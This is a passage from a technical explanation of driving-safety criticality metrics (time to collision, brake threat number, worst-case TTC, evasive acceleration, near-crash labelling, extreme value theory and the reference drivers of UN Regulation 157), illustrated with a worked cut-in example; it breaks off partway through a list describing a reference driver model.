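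The *brake threat number* (BTN) shows whether the vehicle can brake hard enough, by dividing the required deceleration by the greatest deceleration available. The cut-in requires 2 m/s², so with 8 m/s² available its BTN is 2 / 8 = 0.25. On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s², the BTN is 0.5. If the BTN is above 1, braking alone cannot prevent the collision, although steering still might. The *steer threat number* is the same ratio for sideways acceleration. Both ratios require an estimate of the grip between tyres and road, which aerial recordings of traffic do not provide.

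*Time to react* (TTR) is how long the ego vehicle can continue its current motion before it must act to avoid a collision. Engineers calculate the last moment at which each of several manoeuvres, usually braking, steering and accelerating hard, would still avoid the collision, and take the latest of those moments. If no manoeuvre would work even now, TTR is minus infinity.

In the cut-in, the ego vehicle can wait 1.88 seconds before braking, by which time the gap has shrunk to 6.25 m and it needs its full 8 m/s² of braking. If it could instead escape by moving 2 m sideways at 8 m/s², which takes 0.71 seconds, it would have to begin steering within 1.79 seconds. Braking therefore leaves slightly more time, and the TTR is 1.88 seconds. Steering leaves more time if the ego vehicle approaches a stationary car at 30 m/s, because it would have to begin braking 1.9 seconds before the predicted collision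 but steering only 0.7 seconds before it. Automated vehicles may be able to make such late steering manoeuvres, which human drivers seldom attempt, so a measure limited to braking can overstate the danger for them.

If a short list of manoeuvres omits one that would have worked, the calculated time-to-react (TTR) is too low. Söntges, Koschi and Althoff, in *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets*, calculate an upper limit instead. They work out every state the vehicle could reach and find the time after which no evasive manoeuvre is possible. In one urban scene from Lin and Althoff, testing selected manoeuvres gave a TTR of 1.25 seconds and the reachable states gave an upper limit of 2.00 seconds, so the true TTR lies between the two.

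The same calculation gives the *drivable area*, the set of positions the ego vehicle can reach without a collision. Starting from the vehicle's present state, the software applies every control input that the vehicle's physics allow, removes the states in which the vehicle would overlap another road user, and repeats this at the next time step. It then projects the remaining states onto the road. Suppose the ego vehicle in the cut-in stays in its lane and can hold its speed or brake at up to 8 m/s². After 2 seconds, its front bumper can be anywhere along a 16 m stretch of road. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² throughout, the ego vehicle can reach only 5 m of that stretch without a collision after 2 seconds, and it has no collision-free positions left after 2.5 seconds.

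Unlike required deceleration, drivable area reflects several obstacles and escape routes at once. But it counts hard shoulder the same as clear lane unless the engineer excludes the shoulder, and it depends on the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead in time the calculation extends. Lin and Althoff report 78 m² for a rural scene with a 2-second horizon and 648 m² for the urban one with a 7.5-second horizon, so the larger area does not show that the urban scene was safer.

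### What the other driver will do

Except for the smaller drivable area, all the cut-in values so far assume that the car ahead holds its speed. But a car that cuts in may well be about to brake for a queue. The table uses the same starting positions and speeds and varies only what the car ahead does next. The TTC column assumes that the ego vehicle does not react.

| Car ahead | TTC | Required deceleration | BTN |
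|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates at 1 m/s² | 2.9 s | 1 m/s² | 0.13 |
| Holds its speed | 2.5 s | 2 m/s² | 0.25 |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | 2.1 s | 4 m/s² | 0.50 |
| Brakes to a stop at 8 m/s² | 1.5 s | 9 m/s² | 1.13 |

Required deceleration differs by a factor of nine between the first and last rows, while TTC differs by a factor of less than two. In the last row, braking cannot prevent the crash. The ego vehicle needs 30² / (2 × 8) = 56.25 m to stop and the other car needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m. Even if both brake at the same instant, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 31.25 m to avoid a collision, and the gap is only 25 m. It hits the other car at 10 m/s. Gentle braking would have been enough if the other car had kept its speed.

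Analysts sometimes use this shortfall, here 6.25 m, as a metric. *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* (2023) describes the *potential index for collision with urgent deceleration* (PICUD) as the distance left between two vehicles after both brake equally hard to a stop, with the follower starting after a reaction time. For the cut-in, PICUD is −6.25 m with no reaction time, and each 0.1 s of reaction time lowers it by 3 m.

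The last row also shows how a standard formula can fail when it assumes a motion continues for too long. To allow for a braking leader, engineers usually add its deceleration, here 8 m/s², to the required value of 2 m/s², which gives 10 m/s². That sum assumes the leader keeps slowing for 5 seconds, but it stops after 2.5 seconds and stays at rest. Allowing for the stop gives 9 m/s². Both results exceed the available 8 m/s², but with stronger brakes the difference could decide whether the scenario counts as avoidable.

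*Worst-case time to collision* (WTTC) is the shortest time in which any possible movement of the two road users could bring them into contact, so it doesn't require a single prediction of how they will move. If both vehicles in the cut-in can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction, the worst case is the ego vehicle speeding up while the other car brakes. They collide when 25 − 10t = 8t², which is after 1.25 seconds, half the ordinary TTC.

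However, harmless traffic also gets low WTTC values. Two cars side by side on a motorway, 2 m apart, have a WTTC of 0.5 seconds under the same assumptions. Westhofen and colleagues excluded the measure from their left-turn analysis because it could not adequately distinguish an uncritical pass from a close encounter. Lin and Althoff add that a warning threshold is hard to set because worst cases are so rare in real traffic.

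Some testers accept those false alarms. Wagner, Knoll and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and BMW want a safety measure for testing to have no false negatives, because a dangerous scene rated as safe could hide a fault in the vehicle. In Lin and Althoff's rural scene, the ordinary TTC was 3.70 seconds, which looks comfortable unless the car ahead brakes fully, and the WTTC was 0.80 seconds. In the urban scene, the TTC was infinite and the WTTC was 1.10 seconds, because another road user could have drifted into the ego vehicle's lane. WTTC therefore suits a first pass through recorded data, and *Worst Time To Collision (WTTC)*, an entry in the review's online catalogue, Criticality Metrics, recommends it for this. A narrower metric can then sort the scenes that the first pass keeps.

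A prediction can also weight possible futures by their probability. Suppose one car in a thousand brakes to a stop immediately after cutting in and the rest hold their speed. A constant-speed prediction then shows an easily avoidable collision in every cut-in, and a worst-case prediction shows an unavoidable one. A probabilistic calculation gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that braking will not be enough. *PRISMA* (2023) estimates risk this way by simulating many possible continuations of a scene, with variations based on recorded traffic. Engineers can include a model of their own driving system in the simulation, but the estimated risk then depends on that system as well as the scene. The estimate also depends on how well the recordings represent rare behaviour such as sudden stops.

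*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) identifies predefined assumptions about motion as the main limitation of kinematic measures. For the cut-in, changing only the assumption about the car ahead raises the BTN from 0.13 to 1.13.

### From a value at each instant to one score

TTC, BTN and most of the other metrics give a value for a single scene, but testers often need one score for a whole scenario. Common ways to get one include taking the lowest, highest or average value, or a percentile. Westhofen and colleagues find no method that is best in general.

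Suppose the ego vehicle in the cut-in holds its speed for one second, then brakes at 5 m/s² until it matches the other car's speed. Its TTC is 1.5 seconds when it begins to brake, falls to a minimum of 1.4 seconds because the vehicle is still closing in, and then rises. *Time to accident*, the TTC when the first evasive action begins, is therefore 1.5 seconds. It measures how late someone reacted, but an analyst has to decide when the evasive action began. Finding the minimum TTC is much easier to automate.

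Two other scores use a limit on the TTC. *Time-exposed TTC* (TET) is the total time spent at or below the limit. *Time-integrated TTC* (TIT) also measures how far below the limit the TTC falls, by adding up the difference between the two over that time:

TIT = ∫ (limit − TTC) dt, over all moments when TTC ≤ limit.

The table compares the late braking with a run in which another car darts across the ego vehicle's lane. In that run, the TTC is 0.5 seconds for a tenth of a second and infinite before and after. The table's 2-second limit is only illustrative.

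| Run | Lowest TTC | TET | TIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late braking behind the car that cuts in | 1.4 s | 1.9 s | 0.81 s² |
| A car darts across the lane | 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 0.15 s² |

The car that darts across is the more critical case by lowest TTC, but much less critical by TET or TIT. The lowest TTC does not reflect how long the danger lasted, and one bad frame from a tracking camera can determine it. The TET does not reflect how close the collision came once the TTC was below the limit. The TIT combines duration and closeness into one number, so a long mild approach and a short severe one can get the same score.

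Averages and percentiles discard other information. In a 20-second recording at ten frames per second, the 5th percentile of the TTC leaves out roughly the worst second, which may be the only dangerous one. Dividing the TET by the length of the recording makes runs of different lengths comparable, but the result for the late braking is then 19% in a 10-second clip and 3% in a one-minute clip of the same event.

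The *crash potential index* is an effort metric that averages, over a whole scenario, the probability that the required deceleration exceeds what the vehicle can achieve. It treats the achievable deceleration as uncertain because brakes and road surfaces vary, which makes the score more realistic than one based on a fixed limit. Because the score is an average, it falls as the recording includes more uneventful driving.

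If several road users are present, engineers also have to combine values across them. They usually use the value for the most critical pair, which gives a car boxed in on three sides the same score as a car with one equally close neighbour. Infinite values also make comparisons difficult. *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* notes that an analyst cannot compare the TTC to the vehicle in front with the TTC to the one behind if either is undefined.

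### Movement in two dimensions

If a lorry drifts sideways into a car beside it while both are moving forward at the same speed, the ordinary time to collision (TTC) is infinite until they touch. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) offers a general remedy by defining a potential collision as a predicted overlap in space between a vehicle and any other object.

In 2023 Guo and colleagues proposed a two-dimensional TTC that calculates the time until the forward gap closes and the time until the sideways gap closes. Each time counts only if the vehicles would also overlap in the other direction at that moment, and the TTC is the smaller of the times that count. Suppose two cars, each 1.8 m wide, are side by side with their centre lines 3.5 m apart. If one drifts towards the other at 1 m/s, they touch after (3.5 − 1.8) / 1 = 1.7 seconds.

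This version assumes that both vehicles point the same way, which is wrong in a sharp lane change and badly wrong for an articulated lorry, whose trailer can point in a different direction from its cab. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, corrected this by converting the lorry's dimensions and speeds into the car's frame of reference, treating the cab and trailer separately. They tested the corrected measure in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on 30 randomly generated cut-ins by a lorry. It identified 14 of 15 sideswipe collisions, compared with 7 for the earlier version, and reduced the average prediction error for sideswipes by about 20%. The test was small and entirely simulated, but the correction is geometric, so it should carry over to real lorries if sensors can measure the trailer's angle.

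A two-dimensional TTC still does not measure the effort needed to avoid a collision. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends required deceleration to every direction. It defines *evasive acceleration* as the smallest constant relative acceleration between two vehicles, in any direction, that prevents a predicted collision. In the cut-in, braking needs 2 m/s², but a sideways acceleration of only 0.64 m/s² would move the ego vehicle 2 m sideways in 2.5 seconds, enough to avoid the collision. The evasive acceleration is therefore no more than 0.64 m/s². Because it is a relative acceleration, its value is the same whether one vehicle does all the accelerating or both share it.

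Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a recorded merge in which one driver braked to let the other in. Evasive acceleration rose to 1.21 m/s² and fell once the braking took effect. Two versions of two-dimensional TTC kept decreasing and reached their lowest values, 1.64 and 1.37 seconds, when the evasive acceleration was only 0.07 m/s², then jumped to infinity. In a side-on crash in Hunan, China, the evasive acceleration was 1.25 m/s² at 1.7 seconds before impact and 32 m/s² at 0.1 seconds before.

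The merge shows a fault in TTC, which can remain low after a driver has almost resolved the conflict. But evasive acceleration is calculated from only the two road users in the pair, so the smallest acceleration that avoids a collision between them may lead into a third car, a kerb or oncoming traffic. An engineer who uses it to rank motorway cut-ins would also have to check whether the next lane is free. The drivable area accounts for those obstacles, but it takes more computation and requires a prediction for every road user nearby.

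### Pedestrians and cyclists

Assuming constant velocity works particularly poorly for pedestrians, because they can stop or turn within a step. Someone walking along a pavement parallel to the road has an infinite TTC until they step off it. Recent metrics therefore use the area a pedestrian could reach. *EPSM* (2025), which presents a measure of how safely a vehicle perceives its surroundings, gives the highest criticality to any pedestrian closer than about 5 to 6 m, whichever way they are walking.

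Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, replace the fixed distance with a calculation. They estimate the area a pedestrian could reach in a given time at a fast walk of 2.8 m/s, and the area the vehicle could reach in the same time. The pedestrian's area is roughly circular, but shifted slightly forwards because turning back takes time. If the two areas overlap, the pedestrian is critical. Anyone on the road ahead within twice the vehicle's braking distance also counts as critical, and a minimum zone of 6 m ensures that this includes people crossing in front of a stationary car.

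Gamerdinger and colleagues tested this metric on DeepAccident, a synthetic dataset of simulated crashes. TTC identified only 3% of the pedestrians labelled critical, although 99% of its selections were correct. The new metric identified 45%, still less than half, and 96% of its selections were correct. However, the labels may favour the new metric. The researchers derived one set by combining existing metrics and another from the area each road user could reach, which is close to the rule they were testing.

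Cyclists fall between pedestrians and cars in manoeuvrability because they can swerve quickly but cannot turn on the spot. For the labels based on reachable area, Gamerdinger and colleagues assume a bicycle can steer up to 22.5 degrees to either side, so its reachable area is a zone ahead of the rider instead of a circle. They then trained classifiers to predict criticality for every type of road user from data such as position, size and relative speed. The best one found 94% of the objects labelled critical, and 93% of the objects it flagged had that label. They chose its decision threshold on the same data they used to test it, which inflates these figures. A classifier trained this way also reproduces whatever definition of criticality was used to label its training data.

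## Where thresholds come from and whether they predict crashes

The literature often uses a TTC of 1.5 seconds and a required deceleration of 3.35 m/s² as thresholds. Both come from research on human drivers, and the TTC threshold appeared early on as a rule for observers standing at an urban junction.

### Counting near-misses at the roadside

Crashes at any one junction are so rare that engineers may need years of records to judge how safe it is. In the late 1960s, a team at General Motors tried counting *traffic conflicts* instead, encounters in which road users would collide if nobody changed course. In *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, Hayward (1972) proposed time to collision (TTC) as an objective scale for detecting near-misses. Hayward used the lowest TTC in an encounter to measure how close the road users came to a crash.

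Researchers at Lund University in Sweden developed their own method in the 1970s, which Hydén's *The development of a method for traffic safety evaluation* (1987) describes at length. It uses the time to accident, measured when evasive action begins, instead of the lowest TTC. *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, by Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, reports that the first version, applied at an urban intersection, counted a conflict as serious if this time was below 1.5 seconds.

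The fixed limit did not work at rural intersections, where traffic is faster. A driver travelling at speed v who starts braking T seconds before the collision point has a distance of vT in which to stop, which takes a deceleration of v / 2T. With T at 1.5 seconds, that is 2.8 m/s² at 30 km/h, which is fairly gentle braking, and 8.3 m/s² at 90 km/h, which is about the most the tyres can give. The Swedish researchers therefore made the limit depend on speed. The current manual, *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (Laureshyn and Varhelyi, 2018), grades each conflict on a chart of time to accident against speed and classes those above severity level 26 as serious.

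According to the manual, observers who use its scale train for a full week and need recalibrating against each other from time to time. They work mostly in towns, in daylight and dry weather. Thirty hours of observation at a site used to yield enough serious conflicts for an analysis, but more recent studies found 75 to 80 hours barely enough, which Laureshyn and Varhelyi attribute to safer roads.

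The 1.5-second limit stayed in use without the speed adjustment. *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020), a simulation study of hazard warnings for drivers, applies it to rear-end conflicts on a motorway. The study takes the value from software that the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) developed to find conflicts in simulated traffic. Researchers often justify 1.5 seconds as roughly a human reaction time.

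The same simulation study takes its deceleration limit of 3.35 m/s² from a 2005 work by Archer. That is close to the 3.4 m/s² that US road designers treat as comfortable braking. Wood and Zhang (2021) explain in *Evaluating Relationships between Perception-Reaction Times, Emergency Deceleration Rates, and Crash Outcomes* that US guidance on stopping distances uses the 90th percentile of drivers' reaction times and the 10th percentile of their braking rates, so nine drivers in ten brake harder than the guidance assumes. This caution makes sense for deciding how far ahead drivers must be able to see, but 3.35 m/s² is low as a threshold for danger, since it is only 42% of the braking available to a car that can manage 8 m/s².

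At most closing speeds, the two limits are also reached at different times. When one vehicle follows another and both hold their speed, the required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so the limits coincide only at a closing speed of about 10 m/s. The example cut-in has that closing speed, and without braking it reaches both limits about one second after the other car enters the lane. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the required deceleration passes 3.35 m/s² when the TTC is 3 seconds, compared with less than half a second at 3 m/s.

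Some researchers report results for a range of thresholds instead of choosing one. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) gives the share of time spent beyond each TTC limit from 1 to 4 seconds and each deceleration limit from 2 to 5 m/s², in steps of 0.5. Readers can then see whether a conclusion depends on the cut-off. They still have to check the deceleration formula, because the version printed in the study omits the usual factor of two in the denominator. It would give the example cut-in 4 m/s² instead of 2, which is over the 3.35 m/s² limit instead of under it.

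### What changes when the driver is a machine

Westhofen and colleagues warn that researchers designed the older metrics to analyse human behaviour, and that applying them to automated vehicles requires great care. Suppose that in the cut-in the gap is closing at 10 m/s, the TTC has fallen to 1.5 seconds and full braking gives 8 m/s². A human driver who takes a second to react starts braking with 5 m of gap left, needs 6.25 m, and crashes. An automated vehicle that reacts in 0.2 seconds starts braking with 13 m left and avoids the crash. But if they approach a stationary car at 30 m/s with the same TTC, both crash, because they need 56 m to stop and have only 45 m. A fixed limit borrowed from human drivers can therefore be too strict for an automated vehicle at low closing speeds and too lax at high ones. The human limit is still somewhat relevant to the surrounding traffic, because the driver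 behind the automated vehicle may not be able to match its braking.

Evasive action may also mean something different for an automated vehicle than for a human driver. The Swedish technique measures a conflict's severity at the moment someone takes evasive action, which for a human driver is usually soon after noticing the danger. An automated vehicle might brake hard for a plastic bag it has misclassified as an obstacle, or not brake at all for a pedestrian it has not detected, so a search for hard braking would find the first event and miss the second.

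### How researchers label near-crashes

Naturalistic driving studies fit ordinary people's cars with sensors and record their driving for months or years. The first large one, the 100-Car study, ran around Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C. *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022), which reuses the data, lists forward and rear radar, accelerometers, a gyroscope, GPS and five video channels in each car. The study defined a crash as any collision between the car and something else. A near-crash was an event that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash, where "rapid" meant steering, braking or accelerating that "approaches the limit of the vehicle capabilities". Less severe events counted as incidents. The dataset contains 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes.

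SHRP 2, the second US Strategic Highway Research Program, was much larger. According to *Multitasking additional-to-driving* (2020), it followed 3,546 drivers in six parts of the country between October 2010 and December 2013. There was too much video to watch in full. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) describes a dozen trigger algorithms that searched the trip files for suspicious readings, after which people examined the flagged events and labelled the genuine crashes and near-crashes. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) reports about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes in some 34 million miles, with about 32,000 randomly sampled stretches of routine driving for comparison. These totals include only events that passed review, so they do not show what share of the flagged events the reviewers rejected.

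A trigger's setting greatly affects how much there is to review. The AAA Foundation's *Predictors of Rapid Deceleration Events Among Older Drivers* counted braking events at 0.35 g (3.4 m/s²) and 0.75 g (7.4 m/s²), and found very few at the higher limit. An earlier study of older drivers had found more.

The number of near-crashes per crash varies with how studies define each event. SHRP 2 has about 3.5 and the 100-Car study about 11. *A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment through Inferring Driver's Braking Actions* (2020) reports 3,374 near-crashes and one crash in 30 days of driving, after video review. Early Swedish studies estimated roughly 100,000 serious conflicts per crash. Part of the gap comes from what counts as a crash, since SHRP 2 includes low-risk tyre strikes that police would not record. Estimates of crashes that apply one study's ratio to another study's near-crash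 count could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

### What moving a threshold does

A threshold can miss critical encounters or flag uncritical ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of critical encounters that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of uncritical encounters that it does not flag. Loosening the threshold so that it flags more encounters raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

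The table shows the consequences for a million encounters, 100 of which are truly critical. The sensitivities and specificities are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any values.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Critical encounters flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC below 1 s | 50% | 99.9% | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| TTC below 1.5 s | 80% | 99% | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
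| TTC below 3 s | 95% | 95% | 95 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Even the strictest limit gives twenty false alarms for every correct flag, because uncritical encounters far outnumber critical ones. Overall accuracy does not show this problem, since a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

When critical events are rarer, a smaller share of a detector's flags are correct, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. The conflict predictor *HERMES* detected 95.7% of conflict sequences at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is close to the bottom row of the table. At those rates, 68% of its flags would be correct if one sequence in ten contained a conflict, but only 0.2% would be correct if one in 10,000 did.

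This is why naturalistic studies add a human review. If reviewers check the 50,095 flags in the bottom row, recognise 95% of the real cases and reject 99% of the false alarms, they keep about 90 critical encounters and 500 false alarms. Only 15% of their critical labels are then correct, though this is a large improvement on the trigger alone. The review also can't recover the five critical encounters that the trigger missed.

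Software is starting to do this second step. *AgenticConflictLens* (Khalili, Moshfeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that scans traffic-camera video for possible conflicts, then checks each one and confirms it or records a reason for rejecting it. On 96 hours of video from Bellevue and New York, the system inspected only about a tenth of the footage and scored 0.84 and 0.80 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if sensitivity and the share of correct flags are both high.

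The right threshold depends on what it is used for. A developer collecting test cases can accept many false alarms, but one estimating how often danger occurs cannot just count flags, because nearly all the flags in every row of the table are false.

All of this assumes someone knows which encounters are truly critical. Human reviewers are one standard, but they also apply a definition of criticality. Crashes are a standard that does not depend on anyone's metric, but they can be used to judge near-misses only if the two have a stable relation.

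### Whether near-misses track crashes

The idea behind conflict counting is often drawn as a pyramid, with ordinary encounters at the bottom, conflicts above them and fatal crashes at the tip. If the pyramid's shape were known and stable, a count of conflicts would give the number of crashes. The early evidence was mixed. Davis and colleagues cite two 1984 studies whose graphs show crashes rising with conflicts. They also cite two more comprehensive studies, from 1984 and 1985, in which crashes sometimes rose with conflicts, sometimes fell and sometimes showed no relation.

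In describing the Swedish technique, Laureshyn and Varhelyi write that serious conflicts have a strong statistical relation with police-reported accidents and that analysts can convert them into expected accidents with reasonable accuracy. But they also list as a disadvantage that this conversion "is not very accurate", and they say that very few studies have compared conflicts with accidents at the same site. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* (2008) makes a weaker claim, that such measures correlate "to some degree" with crash history at intersections. FHWA's older *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models* describes continuing debate over how well conflicts predict crashes, partly because observers' judgements are subjective.

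Low correlations do not necessarily count against a measure. Hauer argued in 1982 that

expected crashes = number of conflicts × crashes per conflict,

and actual crashes scatter around the expected number by chance. Take two junctions where the true expectations are one crash a year and two. In any given year there is a 39% chance that the second junction records no more crashes than the first, so even a perfect measure of risk would often seem to have ranked them wrongly. Hauer and Garder (1986), in *Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, developed statistical methods for testing validity with this in mind. For them the usefulness of conflicts depends on how precisely researchers can estimate the number of crashes per conflict, and on whether it stays the same from one place or period to another.

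Connected cars now provide enough data to make this comparison across whole road networks. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compares hard-braking events from Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California (roughly 1.3 million crashes) and 65,500 in Virginia (roughly 430,000 crashes). It models each segment's crash rate as a function of the logarithm of its hard-braking rate, controlling for road type, number of lanes, ramps and curvature.

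The association was positive and statistically significant in both states, and Li and colleagues call hard braking a reliable proxy for crash risk. But the coefficient is 0.23 in Virginia and only 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, a segment with twice the hard-braking rate of an otherwise similar segment has a 17% higher crash rate in Virginia and a 1.4% higher one in California. With 100,000 segments, even an effect that small can be statistically significant.

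The California coefficient of 0.02 explains little of the crash rate in the paper's own case study. One stretch of motorway near San Francisco, where two busy ramps lie within 100 metres of each other, had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average hard-braking rate for the state's motorways. In the model, 70 times the hard braking raises the predicted crash rate by only 9%, while the presence of a ramp multiplies it by about 3.5. Hard braking may still be a good way to find such places, because ramps cause both the braking and the crashes, and the model attributes the extra crashes to the ramps.

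The study has other limits. The braking data come from recent months and the crashes from the previous decade, so the comparison can pick up only lasting features of a road. Li and colleagues do not state the deceleration threshold that defines a hard-braking event. Their result supports the claim that roads with more hard braking have more crashes. It does not show whether a particular hard-braking event came close to being a crash, which someone choosing test scenarios from recorded drives needs to know.

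### Extrapolating from near-misses to crashes

Analysts can use *extreme value theory* to estimate crash frequency from recordings that contain no crashes. Hydrologists use this branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. For traffic, an analyst records the lowest TTC in each encounter and treats a TTC of zero as a crash.

In one version, the analyst keeps only the encounters whose TTC fell below some limit u. For a wide range of distributions, if u is low enough, the share of these in which the TTC falls at least a further y seconds is approximately

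(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the expression becomes e^(−y/σ). The analyst estimates σ and ξ from the near-misses, then sets y equal to u to get the share that end in a crash. A second version of the method uses the worst encounter in each hour or day instead of every encounter below a limit.

The extrapolation is very sensitive to the shape. Suppose a junction has 10,000 encounters a year with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, and σ is 0.2 seconds.

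| Shape ξ | Estimated crashes per year |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37 |
| 0 | 5.5 |
| −0.1 | 0.01 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

With 100 such encounters, an analyst can estimate ξ with a standard error of about 0.1, so the data might not distinguish a junction with dozens of crashes a year from one with a single crash every century. In the last row, the fitted curve ends before the TTC reaches zero, so a crash is impossible under the model. Davis and colleagues describe a similar result in a 1996 study by Campbell and others, which fitted extreme-value distributions to three measures of car-following. All three fits gave crashes a probability of zero.

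According to Campbell and colleagues, the most important assumption is that crashes and non-crashes are random outcomes of the same process. If drivers are attentive in most encounters and looking at a phone in a few, the overall crash probability is a weighted average of two different probabilities. The recordings consist almost entirely of attentive driving, so the fitted tail describes attentive drivers, not the distracted ones, and more data of the same kind will not help much. The standard mathematical results may not hold for such mixtures, but an analyst can reduce the problem by letting the distribution vary with an observable variable. In 2006, Songchitruksa and Tarko let the distribution of post-encroachment times vary with traffic flow, and their predictions were consistent with the recorded crashes at some of the intersections they studied.

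More recent models use recordings made by automated vehicles. Salah and colleagues point to work by Anis and others in 2025 and 2026 that estimates short-term crash risk from such trajectories. The problem of mixtures is acute for automated vehicles. Most of a vehicle's near-misses may happen when it perceives everything correctly and another driver does something rash, while its crashes may happen in the few encounters where it fails to perceive something at all.

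### Whether crashes and near-crashes have the same causes

Critics of near-miss data object that a near-crash is by definition an event in which somebody reacted well enough, so it may be a poor guide to events in which nobody did. A research brief from UGPTI, a transport institute in North Dakota, found that drivers in crashes reacted more slowly and braked less hard than drivers in near-crashes. Drivers who reacted later braked harder in near-crashes but less hard in crashes, as might be expected if some of those who crashed were impaired or never grasped what was happening.

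The best reply is the causal model of Davis and colleagues, which separates the situation a driver faces from the driver's response. Each situation has a smallest evasive action that would prevent a crash, such as braking at 2 m/s² in the example cut-in, and a crash happens when the driver's response falls short of it. Crashes and near-crashes can therefore begin with the same situations and differ only in the response, so the model predicts the finding about late and weak braking. Under this model, near-crashes are still useful evidence about which situations arise and how often.

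But the model also implies that severe situations need not be the main source of crashes. Suppose that each year drivers at a junction face 10,000 situations in which braking at 2 m/s² is enough, and fail to brake that hard in one of them. They also face ten situations that require 7 m/s², and fail in one. Each group produces one crash a year. A near-crash study would concentrate on the ten severe situations and overlook the mild ones that lead to half of the crashes.

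Guo and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, proposed two conditions for using near-crashes in place of crashes when studying distracted drivers: the two must have similar causal mechanisms, and their frequencies must be strongly correlated. Large datasets can establish the correlation, but showing that the mechanisms are similar requires detailed investigation of individual crashes. Whether they are similar may also depend on the type of crash, such as a rear-end collision or a car running off an empty road.

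An automated vehicle may face much the same situations as a human driver, but its chance of responding inadequately depends on its software, so a crash rate per near-crash measured on human drivers does not apply to it. If the software brakes more reliably than people do in severe situations but sometimes fails to detect a car in mild ones, most of its crashes could come from encounters that neither the 1.5-second limit nor the 3.35 m/s² limit would have flagged when the vehicle should have started braking.

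## Whether a competent driver could have avoided the crash

Thresholds on time or braking can identify dangerous scenarios, but a regulator also has to decide which crashes count as failures of an automated vehicle. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h, bans these systems from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex calls a scenario critical if the system may be unable to avoid a collision in it. The annex covers three types: a car cuts in, a car ahead pulls out of the lane, or a car ahead brakes suddenly. A scenario is preventable if a simulated "competent and careful human driver" would avoid the crash, and unpreventable otherwise.

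Preventability therefore defines criticality by difficulty, but uses a human driver's limits instead of the vehicle's. A computer model, the *reference driver*, represents the human, and its reaction time and braking determine whether a crash counts as preventable. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, interprets "careful" as noticing risk in time and "competent" as driving with great skill, which shows best in critical scenarios. A reference driver that lacks skill sets too low a standard, and one that is too careful would hold up traffic.

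### The limit for cut-ins

Regulation 157 also contains a formula that settles many cut-ins without simulating a driver. The system must avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in if

TTC at lane entry > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

Multiplying both sides by the closing speed shows that the gap must exceed the distance needed to lose the closing speed at 6 m/s², plus the distance the ego vehicle gains on the other car in 0.35 seconds. In the example cut-in, the closing speed is 10 m/s, so the limit is a time to collision of 10 / 12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. The car enters with a time to collision of 2.5 seconds and a gap of 25 m, so the system must avoid the crash.

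This limit works the opposite way from the usual TTC threshold. An analyst who uses a threshold of 1.5 seconds flags every cut-in below it as critical. At this closing speed, Regulation 157 gives the system a firm duty only above 1.18 seconds, and a weaker one for the more dangerous cut-ins below that. Cut-ins between 1.18 and 1.5 seconds are therefore critical by the usual threshold and also fall under the system's firm duty.

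The duty to avoid a crash applies only if the other car holds its forward speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it entered the lane. The car counts as entering the lane when the outside of its front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking.

If the car in the example brakes to a stop at 8 m/s² after cutting in, the formula no longer applies. A separate clause requires the system to avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes fully, but not when a cut-in has left less than the minimum following distance. The 25 m gap is only 0.83 seconds of travel, and the minimum is 1.6 seconds even at 60 km/h (national rules apply above that speed). The system then has only a general duty to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

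### A driver who reacts late and brakes hard

For scenarios in general, the annex offers two reference drivers as guidance. "Performance model 1" can only brake, and it handles a cut-in in four steps:

1. It ignores the other car until the car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its own lane, because cars normally wander that much.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking.
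3. It brakes only if the TTC is below 2 seconds.
4. It builds up to a deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) over 0.6 seconds and holds it.

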